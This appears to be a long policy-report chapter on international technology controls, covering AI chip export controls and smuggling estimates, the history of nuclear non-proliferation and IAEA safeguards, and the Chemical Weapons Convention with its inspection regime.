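Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country with looser rules and then forward them to China. In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in South-East Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment described in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the officer saw dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. The United States had eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by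 the end of 2026.

Investigators often learn about a shipment too late to stop it. In the prosecutions that *5G CATS* (2026) describes, they traced the chips through shipping and payment records months or years after the sale.

The most detailed estimate of the total is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The paper adds up alleged cases from indictments and news reports, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling. A separate calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each probably sells. The combined estimate is that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

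Earlier work gives lower central figures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips of all kinds, and a ChinaTalk analyst extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three in units of one H100:

| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI's estimate | Epoch AI's 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
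| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

The ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the three findings are not independent. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose the known cases account for 150,000 smuggled chips. If that is 80 per cent of the total, the total is about 190,000, but if it is 10 per cent, the total is 1.5 million.

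By Epoch AI's count, two of the known cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power allegedly diverted. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. The United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The company has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The missing processors may also have gone somewhere other than China.

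Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with the other evidence, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

### What Chinese developers have to work with

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million, so China's share would be about 14 per cent.

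The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimates that rented foreign chips supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22 per cent, according to Mint. If both figures are right, nearly half of China's supply depends on routes that Washington is now trying to close. The rest includes legal purchases, which can be very large. The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a House committee and reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. If most were H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, the government approved more computing power in six months than Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in two years. However, Beijing kept many of those chips out of China.

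Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

### Time bought, or a rival created?

Supporters of the controls say that these shortages have given the United States more time. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1 or 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

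Feith's figures show that China has far less computing power than the United States, but they don't show how much of the gap the controls caused. Nvidia once supplied 90 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese chipmakers were well behind before 2022. The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Researchers in both countries put the gap between models at about six months, Mint reports. Scientific papers and published models cross borders as easily as PGP did, and they let developers with fewer chips catch up.

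Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues by contrast that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, who gain customers they could not otherwise have won. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but people who do not sell chips have found evidence that China is adapting to the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more costly and uncertain, and that Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing power. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, also attributes the focus on efficiency partly to limited computing power, and describes an aggressive Chinese effort to make nearly everything in the chip supply chain at home.

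This evidence shows that China is trying to replace American chips, but not that the 2022 controls started the effort. Toner points out that Chinese leaders were planning for self-sufficiency by 2015 because they expected the United States to cut them off. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed their fears well before the AI chip rules. She thinks the chip controls may have added to the effort, and the controls on chipmaking tools probably added little.

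Much of the disagreement depends on whether demand or supply limits Huawei. If Huawei lacks buyers, banning Nvidia's sales to China gives it a market and speeds up the switch to Chinese chips. If it already sells every chip it can make, extra customers do not help until it gets better tools and more memory. The forecast that its share will shrink without foreign memory suggests that supply is the limit, at least for the next few years. Over a longer period, a guaranteed market could still attract the investment that ends the shortage. The case for controlling tools and memory is therefore stronger than the case for controlling chips alone. Toner complains that officials have neglected the tools while arguing about chips.

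### Preventing misuse and keeping a lead

The controls' success is hard to judge, partly because American officials have given different accounts of their purpose. Toner recalls that the early arguments concerned Chinese weapons and human-rights abuses, although drones and surveillance cameras mostly do not need huge data-centre chips. The aim then became to slow China's development of the most advanced AI. More recently David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market. Selling H200 chips to China serves Sacks's aim but works against the aim of slowing China's AI development.

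These aims differ from preventing catastrophic misuse by a terrorist or a criminal group. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated that ten V100s, older Nvidia chips that anyone can buy second-hand, would provide enough computing power for all the campaigns it examined, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Lowering the export threshold would not solve this, because ordinary medical and commercial uses of AI need more computing power than the attacks do.

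Puri's examples are serious crimes rather than catastrophes, and he acknowledges that models small enough for such hardware may not yet be able to carry out every campaign. Help with a biological weapon might require a larger model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so once a developer publishes an open-weight model, a small group can run it on hardware that export officers won't notice.

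The controls could still delay such misuse indirectly. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best American models by some months. If a shortage of chips slows those companies down, dangerous capabilities reach the public later, which helps if governments and companies use the extra time to strengthen their defences. Similarly, a national lead in AI reduces the danger only if the leading country uses the extra time to work on safety. Some researchers hope to gain a more lasting benefit from the concentrated supply of chips by using the chips to verify international agreements on AI.

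The US government has also tried licensing AI models directly, which raises some of the same difficulties as the earlier controls on encryption. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an official letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. It could do this because customers used the models over the internet, whereas PGP users had their own copies of the software.

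## Nuclear weapons: inspections, supplier controls and treaties

The American controls on AI chips are one government's policy, which it has changed repeatedly. Nearly every government accepts some common rules on nuclear weapons, and inspectors check whether countries follow them. This system took about half a century to build, after a much more ambitious plan failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the terms. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces these terms to the March 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted.

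The advisers thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still have power stations that used fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme broke down.

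Baruch made the plan tougher on the Soviet Union and more favourable to business, leaving mining and refining to private companies. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have studied the results and then abandoned the plan.

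Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The proposal was also weak on inspection. According to papers from Stalin's archive described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin agreed to add permanent inspection bodies.

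On 31 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials were just as reluctant. They wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

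Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other side's military secrets, a problem that goodwill might not have solved. Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as a threat to their security. Iran's government makes a similar complaint about inspections today.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs too. Meanwhile the United States and others were selling research reactors abroad. In 1957 governments had set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to help spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not use it for weapons. (People who want an "IAEA for AI" mostly have the second job in mind.)

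The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between two groups of countries. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but they promised not to help anyone else get such weapons. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

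Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check the members without nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed members' disarmament promise has no deadline and nobody to enforce it. India refused to join partly for this reason, and Pakistan and Israel have also stayed out.

The treaty also lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have reserved for an international authority. A member can therefore legally come close to building a bomb, as long as inspectors can see the material. A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

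### Why bomb material is a chokepoint

The two bomb materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, are hard to make for different reasons. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same chemically and weighs only about 1 per cent more. Separating the two takes a large plant, now usually one with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and workers have to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

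In the Manhattan Project, the sites that produced fissile material took more than four-fifths of the money, while the laboratory that designed the bombs took about 4 per cent. Secrecy about design has been a weaker barrier than the difficulty of producing the material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and experts thought their design would probably work.

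A terrorist group is therefore unlikely to make its own bomb material and would have to steal or buy it. A government can make its own, and enriching uranium for civilian use already takes much of the effort needed, because most of the effort comes at the start, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. The table uses the standard measure of enrichment effort, separative work, and assumes that the plant's waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

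| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Work already done towards 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Power-station fuel | 59% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

### How inspectors keep track of it

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with the government declaring what nuclear material it has and where. The government also supplies the design of each plant so that inspectors can compare it with the building.

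Next comes accounting. The operator of each plant keeps books rather like a bank's, and inspectors check them with this sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left, so if inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is missing. At a power station nothing should be missing, because inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. At a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a 1 per cent error in that amount would be 80 kg. In 2003 Japan announced that 206 kg was unaccounted for at an older plant, at Tokai, after a quarter of a century. Officials later recalculated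 the gap as 59 kg, and nobody has shown that anyone stole any of it.

Because accounting leaves such gaps, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras between visits. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. Cameras record movements around storage ponds and other sensitive places. If the seals or cameras fail, the IAEA loses what it calls "continuity of knowledge" and has to establish again what material is there.

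Finally, inspectors visit to count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles can reveal what a plant has been enriching.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a set time, which is shorter for material that a country could turn into a bomb quickly.

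| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These quantities may be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and in the 1990s analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting them to an eighth. That would have made the accounting problem at large plutonium plants much worse.

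Even prompt detection only alerts other governments to a violation. The IAEA's board of 35 governments can declare that a country has broken its commitments and refer it to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

### Four failures and the repairs that followed

**India.** Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it.

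The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its rules in 1978. Its members, now 48 governments, agree to export listed nuclear items only under safeguards and to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology. The rules are not legally binding, and the group decides by consensus. In 2008 it exempted India from its usual requirement that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Supporters pointed out that the deal brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also gave a country outside the NPT much of what the treaty's members had received for renouncing nuclear weapons.

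Iraq had joined the treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had used powerful electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and export officials were not looking for. The old safeguards could confirm that declared material was still in place but were not designed to find what a government had hidden.

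The Suppliers Group added dual-use equipment to its lists in 1992. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires governments that accept it to report uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing as well as stocks of material. It also gives inspectors wider access, at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice in some cases when they are already on the site. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has reason to refuse it.

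**The Khan network.** In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies and middlemen in several countries. The network got round supplier controls because Pakistan was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the middlemen had parts made in places with weak export laws, such as Malaysia.

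In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to control exports of related materials. Many poorer countries have passed such laws but have few officials to enforce them.

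North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Soon after inspections began in 1992, samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused it of enriching uranium as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

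Safeguards worked in this case, because inspectors noticed the discrepancy within months. But nobody was willing to risk a war by acting on it when North Korean artillery could reach much of Seoul. Governments have since suggested that a country leaving the NPT should have to return the nuclear equipment it bought as a member, but they have not amended the withdrawal clause.

### Securing what the Soviet Union left behind

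When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four new countries and its bomb material was in dozens of poorly guarded buildings. The danger was theft, which the NPT was not designed to stop. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, in amounts that fell within the plant's normal accounting losses, and police caught him by accident.

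In late 1991 the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for dismantling and guarding Soviet nuclear weapons. The money went on fences, alarms, secure railway wagons and the destruction of missiles and submarines. The programme's budget was typically a few hundred million dollars a year, well under 1 per cent of American defence spending. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia.

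Related deals removed nuclear material. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States also bought fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian uranium, most of it taken from weapons, and this fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity. By the IAEA's measure, 500 tonnes is enough for about 18,000 bombs.

The best evidence that this work reduced the danger of theft is the material it removed, because nobody can steal uranium that a power station has used as fuel. Russia ended most of the cooperation by the end of 2014, so outsiders now know less about how well it guards its remaining material.

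### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT and then built a bomb.

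That record is much better than Kennedy feared, but his figure was a warning about what might happen, and many countries that could have built a bomb never decided to. The treaty also attracted countries that did not want a bomb. This selection problem makes any treaty's effect hard to measure.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. They estimated how willing each government was to accept nuclear commitments in general, based on which other nuclear agreements it had joined. Among countries with similar attitudes, NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself had an effect.

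The rival explanation is that alliances and American pressure were the main reasons countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had less need of their own bombs because they could rely on American protection. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme, and it gave up buying a French plutonium plant after Washington threatened to reconsider its whole relationship with Seoul. Taiwan had been a member of the treaty since 1970 but pursued the technology anyway, until the United States made it shut down its main research reactor in 1988. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting a programme. If so, judging sanctions by famous failures such as North Korea is misleading, because it leaves out the countries that never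 started a programme.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's method cannot fully separate these explanations. If American pressure makes a government both sign the treaty and abandon its programme, their estimate of the treaty's effect will include the effect of the pressure. But the treaty also makes the pressure more effective, because it gives Washington inspection evidence and a promise that the other government has already made. I don't think either cause explains all of these cases. Pressure seems to have been decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, while the treaty may have mattered more where governments mainly wanted reassurance about their neighbours.

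Argentina and Brazil fit neither explanation well. They were old rivals, and both developed enrichment technology outside the NPT. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) recounts how their physics societies called in 1983 for a system of mutual control. In 1991, when both countries had elected governments, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. They joined the NPT only later in the decade.

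### Why the superpowers limited their defences

The NPT did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals, and by the late 1960s each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. A first strike was therefore pointless, but missile defences threatened to weaken this ability to retaliate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defence that can stop 90. If the other side attacks first with its full arsenal, 910 warheads get through, so the defence is almost useless. But if the side with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the rival can retaliate with only 100, and only 10 of those get through. The rival therefore has reason to fear a first strike. It may build more missiles, keep them ready to launch within minutes, or consider firing first in a crisis.

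The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with this by restricting missile defences. Each superpower could protect two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The two sides could verify most of the limits by satellite, because large radars and launch sites are hard to hide, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This avoided the intrusive inspections that had divided the two governments in 1946.

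The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from smaller powers such as North Korea. A modest defence can be useful against a country with a few dozen missiles. This did not reassure Russia, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defence. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the treaty was meant to remove this reason for building new weapons.

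### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). The two governments exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

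The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, and Trump at first called this a good idea but let the treaty lapse. He wanted a new agreement that included China. China refused, saying its arsenal is far smaller. It has about 600 warheads, according to the Kyiv Independent, while the United States and Russia held about 90 per cent of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025.

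Even without inspections, the limits seem to have had some value. According to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Washington never accused Russia of exceeding them. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told its reporters that the treaty had restrained Russian deployments and that the United States could use its own intelligence to judge whether Russia was complying. Satellite images can show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check.

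Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Both countries could add warheads to existing missiles quite quickly, and neither now has a legal obligation to hold back.

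### Bombing what inspectors were watching

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. They knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but it has given no convincing civilian reason for having so much uranium enriched to that level.

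Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's text of a confidential IAEA report, describes what happened to inspections in Iran in 2025. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures, but Iran cancelled them in November.

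A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heaviest fighting ended in April. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but could not enter Iran's other facilities. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote in his report of 13 November that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. But the agency aims to detect a diversion of this kind of uranium within a month, and by the time of the report it had not verified the stock for seventeen months.

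The strikes destroyed equipment and may have delayed any Iranian bomb, but they also ended the best source of information about the uranium. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes only a small part of the total effort, so a small hidden plant might be enough to do it. On 12 June 2025 Iran had declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The attack prevented the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the facility is.

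Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that the attack led Iraq's leaders, who had been hesitant about seeking nuclear weapons, to pursue them in secret and with determination. Inspectors did not discover the secret programme until 1991.

Iran says that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' authority as legal cover for military strikes, and that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, military action has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. The IAEA replies that a member may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency seems right about the law, but Iran fears, as Soviet leaders did in 1946, that inspections would help an enemy. Other governments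 may notice that North Korea expelled its inspectors, built a bomb and has not suffered a similar attack.

The dispute continued at the conference that NPT members hold about every five years to review the treaty. The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as in 2015 and 2022. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities.

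The treaty remains in force even if a conference fails to agree on a document, but the 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure disastrous for the system. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes, since a regional dispute has blocked agreement each time. That might make a document easier to agree on, but it could also leave out the cases that most need attention. According to Geo News, by the last day the 2026 draft no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme or called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

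## Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

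The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. Many governments that joined it reserved the right to retaliate in kind. According to *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), those reservations largely reduced the protocol to a promise not to use chemical weapons first. A ban on possession is harder to check than a ban on use, because the chemical industry uses many of the same ingredients to make plastics, dyes and medicines.

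### A ban defined by purpose

The convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, a rule called the general purpose criterion, because chemists can invent new poisons faster than diplomats can list them. The definition, as published by the OPCW, covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. For example, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

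Inspectors cannot measure intentions, so the convention adds access controls based on three lists of chemicals, called schedules.

| Schedule | Peaceful uses | Example | Yearly amount that usually triggers a declaration | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or none | Sarin | More than 100 grams | Banned |
| 2 | Some, rarely on a large scale | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Banned since 2000 |
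| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | More than 30 tonnes | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Companies report their activities to their own government, which sends declarations to the OPCW. Companies also report plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The trade limits deny ingredients to countries outside the convention and give those countries' chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

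### The inspection nobody has requested

In a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors check a site against its declaration. By June 2014 they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. The OPCW now usually carries out 241 industry inspections a year, although it planned only 200 in 2024 and 2025. If inspectors spread 241 visits a year evenly over 5,000 sites, they would visit each site about once every 21 years. They concentrate on the riskier sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would not declare its weapons factory, so routine inspections would miss it.

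The convention addresses this through challenge inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Trapp explains that the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can block the request only by a three-quarters majority. The accused country must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover up equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

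No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years. An accuser would have to reveal what its spies know about where to look. The accused might also clear out a small laboratory in four and a half days, then use the clean result to support its denials. It could retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's military sites. Asking questions quietly through diplomats carries none of these risks, and each year without a challenge inspection makes requesting the first one seem more drastic.

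*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. A request would have forced Syria either to admit inspectors or to break the convention openly. But it might not have produced quick answers. OPCW inspectors already in Damascus that month took a week to reach the scene of a gas attack, partly because gunmen fired on their security team.

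### The Australia Group's export lists

In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought many of the ingredients legally from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to agree on common controls. The resulting Australia Group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. They require export licences for dual-use factory equipment and biological materials, and for chemicals on a shared list, some of which are not on the convention's schedules. Members have also agreed that if one of them refuses a sale, the others will consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The arrangement is not legally binding.

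Iran and some other members of the convention object that the group discriminates against them. The convention promises its members the fullest possible trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. These governments argue that a country that has declared its factories and accepted inspections should not also need approval from a group it does not belong to. The group meets in private, and a buyer who is refused may never learn why.

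The group's defenders reply that the convention also forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, so exporters have to check where their goods are going. They add that governments refuse few licences. Syria strongly supports their case, because it hid part of its weapons programme while it was a member of the convention. India, long a critic of such clubs, joined the Australia Group in 2018, which makes the group less of a Western club but does not help the countries still outside it.

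### Destroying 72,000 tonnes

Eight countries declared chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. The last American chemical munition, a rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) then announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared.

The convention set a deadline of 2007 for destroying stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In the mid-1980s the US Army had expected to spend $1.7 billion and finish by 1994. The programme cost around $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million for each of the 27,800 tonnes the country declared. Many of the weapons were old and leaking. The law prevented the Army from moving them between states, so it built a plant at each storage site. Opposition to incinerators led Congress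 to require other methods at two of the sites.

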